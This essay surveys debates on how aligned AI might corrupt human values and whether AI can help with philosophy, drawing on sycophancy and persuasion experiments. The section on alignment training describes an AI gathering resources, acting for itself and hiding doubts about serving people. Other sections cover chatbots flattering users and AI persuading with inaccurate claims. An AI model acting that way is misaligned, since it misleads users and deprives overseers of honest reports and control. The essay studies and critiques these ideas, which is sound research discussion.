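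### Christiano's version of the argument

Paul Christiano agreed that the problem was real. He asked Dai for a positive argument that the risk was large, and then wrote one himself. It has six steps:

1. What people value may depend heavily on their surroundings. Values may withstand the kinds of change that occur naturally but not new kinds.
2. Values could therefore change quickly. The change within one generation might be enough to halve the value of the future.
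3. AI may speed up the causes of such change far more than it speeds up research on preventing it. Christiano thought the chance of this was perhaps 50%.
4. How well people prevent harmful change may depend largely on how well they understand it.
5. What they understand when they develop AI therefore matters a great deal. Several generations' worth of change could happen before new research makes today's understanding obsolete.
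6. Present understanding may be poor, and researchers may have a realistic chance of improving it greatly.

The first step needs explaining, because values have always changed and few people today wish they had their distant ancestors' values. Christiano suggested that people who have benefited from past changes may have reason to accept more of the same kind. That reason would not extend to new kinds of change, such as those AI might cause.

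Christiano called the argument "conjunctive", meaning that it works only if every step is true. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 26% chance of being true. He expected there to be other arguments for the same conclusion and wanted to find the uncertainties they shared. Dai thought the danger was comparable to that of badly motivated AI, while Christiano guessed that work on it would do about a tenth as much good as work on alignment.

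Christiano had two main doubts. He thought cautious people could protect their values from the pressures that change them, and so avoid the rapid change in the second step. He also thought most people would not use a better understanding of value corruption if they had it, which weakens the fourth step.

### Sheltered reflection

The protection Christiano describes is an extreme form of the arrangement in which Alice reflects while her AI competes with Bob's. A person lives apart from the contest, or even spends part of the time in cold storage, and thinks and matures at their own pace while an aligned AI manages their resources. They take control when they are ready. The AI may have to do many strange things to stay competitive, but none of them affects what the person values.

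Dai had proposed a similar plan, in which final authority over an AI would belong to a group of idealised people, such as computer simulations of particular human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. Running the simulations would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from ordinary people. If those people became corrupted, the AI might later stop relying on them and work out what the idealised group would want. Dai agreed that shelter was valuable but added that even idealised people might not be completely safe.

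Shah was less attracted to the idea. In many situations he would trust people who were there over people reasoning from a safe distance. Christiano replied that sheltered people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and would miss only the ones they were not ready for. But he acknowledged that the shelter itself could change them. They might suspect that they were living in a simulation and act differently, or favour themselves over the people outside.

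The AI also has to make decisions while its principal is away. Dai expected it to face many choices where it did not know what the principal would want or how to ask without doing harm. It would do nothing or settle for poor options that seemed safe if it was too cautious, and ask questions that distorted the principal's judgement if it was not cautious enough. Accepting correction doesn't solve this problem, because correction helps only if the person giving it still has sound judgement.

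Christiano did not think the failures described in Dai's objections to sheltering were likely enough, per doubling of the economy, to change his estimate. His position is reasonable for a rich and patient principal who sees the danger in advance. It is harder to apply to a president or chief executive, who cannot withdraw for years and whose decisions affect others. Principals also have to choose shelter before their judgement suffers, so it protects only those who already care about protecting their values.

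### Principals who do not care

Christiano thought most people did not want to prevent their values from drifting and rarely considered how their preferences changed. A researcher could discover an excellent way to protect people's values and find that hardly anyone wanted it. Trying to make people care would mean competing with many other influences on them.

Dai drew a different conclusion from the same observation. If people pay little attention to how their values change, AI designers have more influence over those changes, which makes research on using that influence well more valuable. Persuading a few designers to build in some protection is also easier than persuading every user to demand it. And if people care a little, reducing the burden of protection could matter a great deal, because they will accept it only when the burden is close to zero.

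Christiano agreed that technology that people accept by default could be a good way to help, though he warned that different groups would compete to influence how values change. He still disagreed with Dai about whether public indifference made research more valuable, but did not think the point was important enough to pursue.

Shah argued that if the people who operate AI systems are cautious, their AI will learn to be cautious too. Dai asked what would happen if only some operators were cautious, since even a few corrupted people with powerful AI could do enormous harm, and the cautious ones might fall behind. Shah wanted either to persuade everyone to be careful or to have someone gain a decisive lead and enforce care on the rest.

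He saw a dilemma for anyone who hoped for a technical solution. If the solution does what operators would want after reflection, a well-motivated AI would do the same without it. If it goes against what they would want, they have no reason to use it. Dai answered that an operator may want help that a well-motivated AI is not competent to give. Someone who wants to know whether an argument is sound or manipulative, for example, needs a well-intentioned adviser that is also good at philosophy.

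### Whether values can be mistaken

Christiano described the general problem as one where society's values will change and people have preferences about how they change. Dai objected that this description implicitly takes a side in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. It suggests that people's preferences are the final standard, so there is nothing for people to be wrong about. Mathematicians would find it odd if someone described their work this way, because they want their beliefs to be true, and their preferences about how those beliefs change are guesses about how to achieve that.

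Dai thought the description made the problem look easier and less serious than it may be. The problem looks easier because an AI would only need to follow its principal's wishes about how to change, even if those wishes were mistaken. It also looks less serious, since even if the principal's values changed in an unwelcome way, the future would at least contain something the principal now valued. But if some values are correct, a civilisation could spend all its resources on the wrong ones and be perfectly satisfied.

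Christiano did not accept that denying moral truth made the task easier. He thought moral realism might even make it easier, since people could use the truth to correct their errors. Dai conceded that realism might help in some ways, but argued more narrowly that the problem is harder if people also have to discover which view of metaethics is correct. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the damage to people's judgement would be greater.

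Dai still thought that moral realism gave designers an extra worry, because users could then be wrong about how they wanted their values to change. Christiano replied that people can be wrong about this without realism too, because what they would prefer may depend on facts they do not know. He added that someone may also prefer to reach the moral truth, if there is one. When Christiano asked for an error possible only under realism, Dai gave his example of the user who would lock in the wrong values. But if "wants" has Christiano's idealised sense, that user is mistaken whether or not realism is true.

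Another reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken at all, since they are the standard by which that person judges mistakes. The reader argued that an AI serving someone who disliked being corrupted would share that dislike and try to prevent the corruption. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but he thought some values were less arbitrary than others. In his view, people have better reason to trust a value they have applied all their lives, or one with a deep philosophical justification, than one that results from a random disturbance in the brain. He revised this picture later in the discussion. Because people apply their values to mental models of the world, he suggested, they may be unable to form any judgement in a truly alien situation, rather than forming a random one.

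A third reader argued that if people can never tell that their values have misled them, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can tell, they are already immune. This overlooks that people may be able to tell only later. Many people recognise after a gambling addiction or years in a cult that something went badly wrong, but they could not see it while they were involved. Protection that worked a year earlier would have helped them a great deal.

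### Avoiding irreversible acts

Shah's main reason for optimism was that a well-motivated AI should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid irreversible acts with large effects until they do. Mistakes could then still be corrected.

Dai replied that nobody can tell which acts are irreversible without already having some values. Every act has some consequences that nobody can undo, even if they are as trivial as moving some air. When people call an act reversible, they mean that they can undo the consequences that matter to them. An AI that is only slightly uncertain about its principal's values can avoid anything that would be a serious and permanent loss on any plausible view of them. But an AI that is very uncertain can safely do almost nothing. Dai gave the example of a negative utilitarian, who thinks that reducing suffering is what matters. Such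 a person might conclude that they should spend everything they have on preventing the settlement of space, because settlement could multiply suffering. On that view, spending a year's income on anything else is an irreversible loss.

Shah said he had meant something less exact. A good employee knows which decisions to take alone and which to check with a manager, and an AI could similarly ask before doing anything that would strike people as crazy. It could mostly continue with the status quo and take on new kinds of work gradually, while people considered its questions very cautiously. Another commenter reported early experiments with a more formal method, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals. The method seemed to produce cautious behaviour even when the researcher chose those goals at random, so an AI might not need to know human values to avoid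 large effects.

This is a good answer to the claim that caution is impossible without a complete account of value, but it works less well against the dangers Dai described. Asking for approval assumes that the person can judge the question safely. A persuasive argument may also change which option someone chooses without changing the options they have. Shah's gradual approach also requires time, which principals in a race may not have.

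### Flattery

Researchers can use today's chatbots to test one premise of Dai's argument, that AI can impair people's judgement while they regard it as helpful. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models' replies contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

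In an experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 1.45 points lower.

Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers made one flattering version of the AI and one that was not, and checked that the flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Participants who talked to the flattering AI felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs. The flattering AI also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may help explain the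 result.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that even one conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to repair interpersonal conflicts.

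These experiments compared two kinds of AI advice, so part of the difference may come from the non-flattering AI making people more self-critical, rather than from flattery making them less so. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers did not observe whether they apologised. But the preference for flattering answers matters for Dai's argument, because users who cannot tell that advice has made their judgement worse will not complain about it, and a developer who trains models on users' ratings will get more flattery.

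A flattering chatbot gives users what they like at the time, so whether it is intent-aligned depends on what "wants" means. If someone asks for advice because they want to understand a quarrel, a chatbot that hides their share of the blame is not doing what they want in Christiano's idealised sense. Most flattery is therefore a failure of alignment on his definition, and better alignment research should reduce it. The experiments show that people are vulnerable in the way Dai's argument requires, but not that an AI trying to help them would exploit the vulnerability by accident.

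*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in people's everyday conversations with language models. Its criteria flag a conversation for review if the AI endorses unfounded beliefs or if the user accepts its factual claims without scepticism. They also cover "value judgment distortion", which includes cases where the AI passes confident moral judgements instead of helping users clarify their own values, tells them what they should prioritise, or is too sure about someone's moral character.

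An AI that bluntly tells a user that they have wronged a friend avoids the flattery studied in the experiments, but it may also be passing the kind of confident moral judgement that *Who's in Charge?* flags. To avoid both problems, a helpful adviser would have to describe the friend's side of the quarrel and leave the verdict to the user. A flagged conversation shows only that harm was possible, since the AI's judgement may have been correct or the user may have ignored it. Researchers would have to see what users did and believed afterwards to find out whether those users had lost any independence.

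### Persuasion

Dai's third example, the wrong but persuasive argument, requires AI to be very good at persuasion and people to be bad at noticing errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

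The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers from a British firm did slightly worse than the debaters.

When 43 of the debaters returned, the researchers let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours of this coaching, the debaters' results improved by only one point, which could have been chance. But the AI did no better than the coached debaters once the researchers held it to similar lengths and speeds. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

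The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

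This supports Dai's view that people can't easily distinguish good information from bad when an AI produces a lot of it. But the claims were mostly about the facts of public policy, and a person may check a moral argument in other ways, such as by noticing that it leads to a conclusion they find horrifying. The AI was also following the researchers' instructions to persuade the participants, who were not its principals. The experiments are therefore closer to the case in which Alice's AI manipulates Bob than to one in which it misleads Alice by accident.

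The result of slowing the AI down gives some support to Dai's suggestion that designers can protect users who take no precautions themselves. A developer could limit how many claims an AI makes in a conversation about politics or morality. But users might find such an AI less informative. Participants in the experiment rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it.

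### From changed opinions to changed values

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Still, the decline is large enough to leave little doubt that most of the effect faded.

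A single conversation therefore did little or no lasting damage. The remaining 1.9 points may even reflect something useful that people learned. Someone who comes to support a policy because an AI told them accurate facts might be glad of the change, and it would then not count as value corruption. Opinions about policy can also change while the underlying values stay the same. If two people both want to reduce poverty but disagree about a tax, one may persuade the other without changing what either cares about.

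On the other hand, Dai is worried about people who live with AI for years. Participants in the study went back to their ordinary lives, where friends, newspapers and their own habits could shift their opinions back. If those friends and newspapers relied on similar AI, they might do this less. Repeated conversations could also have a larger effect than one. If each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, the lasting effect of seven conversations would be about as large as the immediate effect of one. Nobody knows whether they add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question as one for future research.

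A temporary change of mind can do permanent harm if the person acts on it before it fades. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new bonus and detected no remaining effect from either, but the charity still had the earlier donations. Similarly, an AI that changed a head of state's mind for a month could lead them to sign away powers that no successor could recover. Waiting periods before irreversible decisions would help prevent this harm, provided the AI did not keep repeating its argument in the meantime.

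To test for lasting changes in values, researchers could randomly assign people to use different AI assistants, or none, for a year or more. They could measure participants' values before and after, tell them how their values had changed, and ask whether they accepted the change. This would not settle every case, because a participant may judge the change by standards that the AI has also altered. A comment titled *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* adds that ethical systems disagree about which changes are corruption and which are improvement. It also predicts that, as people and AI influence each other more, it will become harder to work out what people would have valued without AI. Researchers can still compare people who seldom use AI with people who use it every day, but the comparison will be less informative once AI has influenced almost everyone's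 teachers, friends and newspapers.

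## Whether wisdom can wait for help from aligned AI

Aligned AI might also improve the judgement of the people it serves, by protecting them while they think and later helping them think better. People would then need little philosophical competence when powerful AI arrives, and the timing claim would be mostly false for wisdom, as Christiano tends to think. This would not work if some philosophical questions had to be answered before AI could help with them, or if AI sped up technology much more than philosophy.

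### The lower bar

Christiano and Dai argued about this while discussing ALBA, an early proposal of Christiano's in which people train a weak AI that then helps to train a stronger one, and so on. Some researchers had thought that designers must settle many philosophical questions before building powerful AI, because the AI would lock in whatever answers they gave it. Christiano proposed that the AI only needs to want to defer to human views about philosophy, and to understand roughly how people want to reflect and how they want to handle their uncertainty in the meantime. For example, it can act on the knowledge that its principal is undecided about moral realism without knowing whether moral realism is true.

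Christiano then listed four worries that might explain why Dai was not satisfied:

1. Christiano's approach could not realistically produce an AI that meets even the lower bar.
2. Meeting the bar would not be enough for people to arrive at correct philosophical views.
3. Ignorance of philosophy would cause trouble soon, measured by how much thinking people and AI had done by then.
4. AI would be much better at helping with technical problems than with philosophical ones, so technology would stay far ahead of philosophy for a long time, even if people eventually found the right answers.

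Christiano addressed whether AI can meet the bar by imagining an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks 100 times faster than his employer. This employee would still understand that he should leave philosophical questions to her. Her answers would be slow by his standards, so he would often have to act on rough guesses about her views, but that would do little harm if few of the questions were urgent. Dai asked how the employee would recognise a philosophical question. Most people have little idea that they should be confused about ethics or what makes a decision rational. Designers could perhaps teach an AI to recognise the problems philosophers already discuss, but not those that nobody has noticed yet.

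Christiano asked whether Dai would have the same worry about delegating his affairs to a brilliant employee today. The comparison supports Christiano's view when AI does the kinds of work that people already delegate, but it is less reassuring about new kinds of work. No employee today could accidentally create a species of conscious creatures, as the computer does in Dai's example of the game.

Dai also described a case in which recognising the problem is not enough. A trading partner proposes to an AI that their two systems merge. The partner sends a new design, with arguments that it is safer, more efficient and fair to both owners, and warns that the AI is falling behind, so its principal's bargaining position gets worse with every second of delay. The AI finds no obvious flaw, but it can't tell whether the principal would consider the terms fair after reflection, or whether the new design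 would preserve the principal's values. It asks the principal for guidance but advises against reading the arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might be dangerously persuasive.

This AI meets the lower bar, since it defers and can tell what it is unsure about. But the principal has neither the time nor a safe way to consider the question. Christiano answered that people could provide their philosophical judgements during training, so that the AI learned to answer such questions well enough by itself. If it could not learn this, he doubted that any other method would remove the time pressure. He admitted that he had not thought of bargaining as a source of competitive pressure, though he still did not expect the loss to be large. His answer sets a higher bar, because an AI that settles the question itself has to be fairly good at philosophy.

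Deference also gives no protection against powerful principals who are sure of a mistaken view, and Dai feared that power would distort their reasoning further. Christiano was less pessimistic about the damage, and he thought Dai was combining two problems: making good decisions in the near future, and preventing a handover of control to AI from permanently distorting society's values. He considered the distortion of values the largest existential risk (a risk of extinction or permanent ruin) by a fair margin. In his view, solving both problems would be at most twice as good as solving the more important one.

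### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argued that a good long-term future seems to depend on correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. He described five ways in which people might get them:

1. People solve all the important problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI.
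3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone settles space. People then spend thousands or millions of years in a "long reflection", perhaps with help from AI.
5. AI is corrigible to its users, and enough of them care about getting philosophy right. Their AI keeps them safe and secures them a fair share of the universe until they have answers, and their ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

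Christiano's hopes rest on the last of these. Dai thought something would probably go wrong on every route, because of competition, the difficulty of coordinating and weaknesses in human judgement.

One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination, and gave an example from physics. Soviet physicists abandoned an approach for years because of a mathematical defect that seemed unavoidable. Others found a way to work with the theory, and it became the most precise in physics, although its mathematics is still inconsistent. The commenter suggested that AI alignment might similarly make progress without resolving every philosophical difficulty. Dai replied that he had claimed only that these were the routes people had found so far, and that if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is some evidence that the problem is hard.

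Another commenter, William_S, asked how much philosophy a fairly good future needs, as opposed to the best possible one. Dai thought there was a significant chance that people would get lucky and need little, but he did not want to rely on it. He thought it fairly likely that they would need at least a hundred years of it. William_S agreed that this was a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not a reason to think a fairly good future was impossible without it.

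Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI and asked why people could not use it to solve metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so AI probably couldn't help much unless people had already made progress on it by the time AI reached human level. Shah thought Dai might mean that AI couldn't help because metaphilosophy is hard, but that would be true whether or not anyone worked on it now, so it was no reason to start. If Dai meant instead that AI couldn't help because people had neglected the subject, Shah saw no reason to believe it, since people could tell the AI that they cared about metaphilosophy and had put it off because other problems were more urgent.

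Shah also asked what it would mean for AI to favour technology over philosophy. Technology already moves faster, so the question is whether the gap would grow faster with AI than without it. If AI makes both ten times faster, each new invention still arrives after as much philosophical work as it would have without AI. But if it makes technology ten times faster and philosophy only twice as fast, ten years' worth of inventions arrive with two years' worth of philosophy. Shah guessed that the gap might even shrink. Animals have some technology but no philosophy, which suggests that people are only just capable of philosophy and that AI has more room to improve on them there. He called his intuitions about this extremely fragile and probably wrong.

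Dai expected the gap to grow for two reasons. Developers may spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. And the obvious way to speed up philosophy is to train AI to imitate and extend human philosophical work, which seemed riskier to him than leaving the work to people, so society would have to accept either that risk or the gap.

Even with equal acceleration, institutions might adopt a good answer too late, a difficulty that neither of them raised. AI might find the answer quickly, but elections, court cases and changes in public opinion would take about as long as before.

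Dai had a better reply to Shah's question about why anyone should start now. His plan was for an AI to switch to taking guidance from idealised people, and he thought nobody was likely to reverse any value corruption that occurred before the switch. Early research could make the switch happen sooner, even if AI would later do the same research much better.

### Mapping the arguments

In late 2025, Dai commented on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord about progress in AI training, asking why so few philosophers worked on alignment. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had moved to AI safety full-time, replied that he had seriously considered the questions on Dai's list of problems for philosophers but chose other work because he found them so intractable. He thought a serious attempt at any one of them would probably take a book and still leave its author unsure of the answer.

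Thornley's example was Derek Parfit, who spent decades trying to settle the main questions of ethics and metaethics in *On What Matters*. Few philosophers found the book convincing. Thornley thought much of the trouble lay in basic intuitions. Bernard Williams, for instance, did not have the concept of a reason for action that Parfit relied on, and Parfit could do nothing to change that. In population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some unwelcome implication.

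Thornley was more hopeful about waiting for AI. He expected aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it would try to act on. He thought it could be very good at mapping the possible positions on a question. It would list the views, show that they covered every possibility, and give the serious objections to each, the replies, the objections to those replies, and so on. A human philosopher may take a career to fill in a small part of such a map, and others can't fully trust that part because people make mistakes.

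Dai answered that the tree of arguments grows exponentially and that nobody knows how much of it people need to see before they can solve a problem. If every argument has three serious replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 arguments, which a person could read in about 25 working weeks at one a minute. The fifteenth contains more than 14 million, which would take over a century. An AI could merge similar arguments and leave out weak ones, but it would need good philosophical judgement, which Dai wasn't confident it would have.

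He added that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. Many people will be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions for them, especially if faster technology keeps producing urgent questions. If they insist on deciding for themselves, they may still get the answers wrong.

Thornley's own explanation of why philosophy is hard supports Dai. If Parfit and Williams disagreed because their basic intuitions differed, a complete map would have shown them exactly where they disagreed without bringing them closer together. And however quickly an AI finds an impossibility proof, people still have to choose which unwelcome implication to accept. But a map could still do a great deal of practical good. For example, it could show a government that a plan it considers obviously right depends on one disputed premise, which may be enough to persuade it to wait.

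Thornley agreed that the difficulty of philosophical problems would be another reason to slow AI down if solving them beforehand would greatly improve the future. But he thought it more promising to ensure that people used AI to solve them afterwards. To that end, he welcomed Dai's newer suggestion that philosophers first make the problems understandable to decision makers.

### Weak and strong competence

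People could rely less on their own judgement if AI became good at philosophy without special effort. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) expected AI to have philosophical competence "in some sense" by the time it approached strong superintelligence. When a reader, Will Aldred, questioned this, Cotton-Barratt explained that he meant a weak form. Weak competence is the ability to reason well about complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, where a clear framework leads to better predictions. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including those in metaethics that seem to have no empirical basis.

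He expected weak competence to develop because it is useful for many tasks and because developers can select for it. They can give an AI a toy problem whose answer they know and check whether its reasoning reaches that answer. He also thought that weak competence was what researchers needed to keep later systems aligned. Their question is ultimately about what would happen, namely whether an AI would do something that its principals would consider terrible if they were better informed. He did not say the same of AI with independent authority to decide what is good, and he remained "pretty worried" that strong competence would not develop.

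The distinction suggests that intent alignment may be easier to delegate to AI than wisdom is. A weakly competent AI could help design a successor that obeys its principal, but it would be much less help to a principal deciding what to order the successor to do.

Aldred put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at "maybe 30 or 40%", assuming that researchers had solved intent alignment. By competent he meant that it would not cause an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence. Taken literally, his estimate implies a 60% to 70% chance that obedient superintelligence would cause one unless developers made a special effort. He also cited forecasters on the site Metaculus, who then gave a 27% chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" within five years of human-level AI. Aldred warned against relying much on that figure,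 because the question was so unlike the site's usual ones. His own estimate rested mainly on Dai's arguments, so it is not independent support for them.

Cotton-Barratt expected the greatest danger when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. At that stage, AI may have automated capabilities research but not safety research, partly because capabilities are easier to measure and partly because good safety research may require philosophical competence. If so, the help he expected by the time of strong superintelligence could come after the most dangerous period.

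### How AI might become good at philosophy

Philosophers who have tried recent models disagree about how useful the models are. Thornley found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, even at tasks close to mathematics such as constructing proofs and counterexamples. He criticised a proof in population ethics by Anthropic's Claude that introduced an axiom and never used it. Claude's output came close to acknowledging this, then argued for the axiom, and finally stated that the result did not depend on it. In a second proof, a formal axiom contained "e.g.". But Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill covers how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, judged that models gave better answers than most undergraduates but worse answers than doctoral students.

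These are impressions, and they quickly go out of date. Thornley did not know which version of Claude had written the proofs, and suspected that a model with more time to think would have done somewhat better. The impressions may also be compatible. A professional can get a lot from a model that produces ten objections, two of them good, by discarding the other eight. But a head of state who asks the same model whether to accept a merger of AI systems may not be able to tell which objections to discard.

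Thornley suggested that the weakness arises because developers can automatically reward a model for a correct answer in mathematics but not in philosophy, and because models learn from text that contains a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning. Aldred had pointed to similar evidence from OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, which did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-response writing.

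Bentham's Bulldog (a pen name) thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they became able to do philosophy, so general reasoning ability may bring philosophical ability with it. The essay also describes two ways to train AI for philosophical ability.

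In what it calls the escalating ladder, human philosophers grade AI on the quality of its reasoning, and developers train the AI to do better. The improved AI then grades the next generation, and so on. This depends on people and AI being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gave the example of Parfit, whose skill is much easier to recognise than to match. But philosophers who admired Parfit's work still rejected his conclusions, so an AI could also earn top marks for skill while being wrong about ethics. Thornley added that checking a philosophical argument isn't much quicker than producing one. If graders can't check arguments properly, each generation of AI may impress its graders more without getting any closer to the truth.

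The other method comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers philosophical questions. This assumes that methods that work in testable subjects also work in untestable ones. A strong preference for simple theories may work well in physics but badly in ethics, where a simple theory can leave out something important. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledged that the plan could fail in this way, especially if moral knowledge depends on starting with the right intuitions.

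Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that making AI able to do such philosophy is probably easier than making it disposed to do so. He sees philosophy as largely a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which is the distributional shift that worried Dai. Different ways of extending a concept may be equally rational, but people may still care which one AI uses, so he wants AI to do philosophy in a way they would endorse on reflection. In his view, superintelligent AI will know how people reason about such cases, just as it will know what they value, but that knowledge won't ensure that it reasons the same way.

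His methods include collecting excellent examples of people extending a concept to a real new case, having top philosophers evaluate AI's reasoning, and having AI help them evaluate work beyond human ability. He would also let AI reflect on its own principles in a contained setting and study the results. Dai commented that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that nobody has a trustworthy standard for checking it. He added that people disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce all the disagreements inside the AI, or find a compromise, and Dai found none of these acceptable.

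### Whether alignment training suppresses philosophy

In December 2025 Dai raised a further difficulty with making AI disposed to do good philosophy. The training that makes AI loyal might also make it worse at reasoning about values. His argument has five premises:

1. A good alignment researcher, human or AI, needs a correct understanding of the nature of values.
2. Nobody has settled what values are, so a good researcher today should be uncertain about it.
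3. On some plausible views, it may be wrong for AI to be fully aligned with people. If moral realism is true, an AI should probably follow objective morality where human wishes conflict with it. If an agent's real values are the ones it would hold after ideal reflection, an AI may have real values that differ from everyone else's.
4. An AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives and behaviour.
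5. A competent agent that is very uncertain about morality will gather useful resources and keep its options open until it knows more, while trying to avoid moral catastrophes. An AI would have reason to do this for itself instead of simply serving people.

Training for alignment would therefore penalise an AI for following good philosophical reasoning to its conclusion. Dai thought the AI might become a firm moral anti-realist, because anti-realism gives it the least reason to doubt that it should be aligned. It might profess uncertainty but avoid applying it to its own values, which could distort its reasoning about AI values in general. Or it might conclude that it should be less sure about serving people, and hide that conclusion. Corrigible AI faces a similar conflict when someone less competent "corrects" it on an important matter. The argument reduced Dai's hope for AI that is both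 aligned and good at philosophy, though he was unsure by how much.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that an AI will fail to be loyal if it is uncertain whether loyalty is right. A doctor may doubt that any ethical theory fully justifies putting her own patients first, and still do so throughout her career. An AI can likewise be aligned without being certain that alignment is morally correct. If its principal wants to know the truth about ethics, an aligned AI also has a reason to report its doubts.

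Training may still have the effect that Dai fears. A developer who sees a model argue that it might owe people nothing will probably train it not to make that argument, without checking whether it was sound. Researchers could look for this effect by giving a model, before and after alignment training, arguments for and against AI obedience with equally serious errors planted in both. If the trained model were better at finding errors in the arguments against obedience but worse at finding them in the arguments for it, the training would have biased its philosophical reasoning.

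A commenter on Dai's argument suggested dividing the work among different systems to avoid the conflict. One system would do philosophical research without seeing itself as an agent whose actions are at stake. Other systems would use the results to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simple tools would follow instructions without claiming philosophical competence. The commenter was unsure whether the conflict would reappear under this arrangement.

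The problem could reappear when one system plans from another's results. If the research system concludes that people are making a serious moral mistake, the planning system must either ignore this or act on it. The safest arrangement is for people to read the conclusion and decide, which keeps them in control and allows the research system to be candid. But the outcome then depends again on whether people have the ability and time to judge the argument well.

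### Questions that cannot wait

Carlsmith agrees with Christiano that people don't have to solve most of philosophy now. They need to take the next few steps well, and they have never known the whole path in advance. Many philosophical mistakes are harmful but not permanent, and people don't need subtle philosophy to see that AI shouldn't kill people or escape from its developers' control. He would first build AI that reliably avoids such behaviour, and then use it to work on harder questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space.

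He makes an exception for manipulation. Direct brainwashing is an obvious case, but philosophers have no good account of where acceptable emotional persuasion ends. AI that can predict precisely how people will respond to each possible wording will face this question constantly, and it often can't ask its principal to decide, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Even asking can influence the principal, as Dai had warned, if they will say yes to one wording and no to another. People would be using such AI to study philosophy or alignment, so it would have to handle manipulation before that work was finished. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of people by AI would be an existential catastrophe.

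One commenter objected that a world in which AI has to make such judgements is already "absurdly dangerous", and that developers should avoid building such AI. If they build it anyway, the timing claim holds for at least this part of wisdom. It also holds for Dai's merger case, where the principal loses bargaining power by stopping to think. A principal needs some philosophical competence just to notice that a decision is of this kind and refuse to be rushed.

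The timing claim is much weaker for questions such as population ethics. People have disagreed about them for a long time without disaster, and they can go on disagreeing as long as nobody uses AI to act irreversibly on one answer. Preventing that may require an agreement among rivals, since one confident government could start settling space while the others were still reflecting. People need this kind of coordination earlier if they leave more of the philosophy for later.

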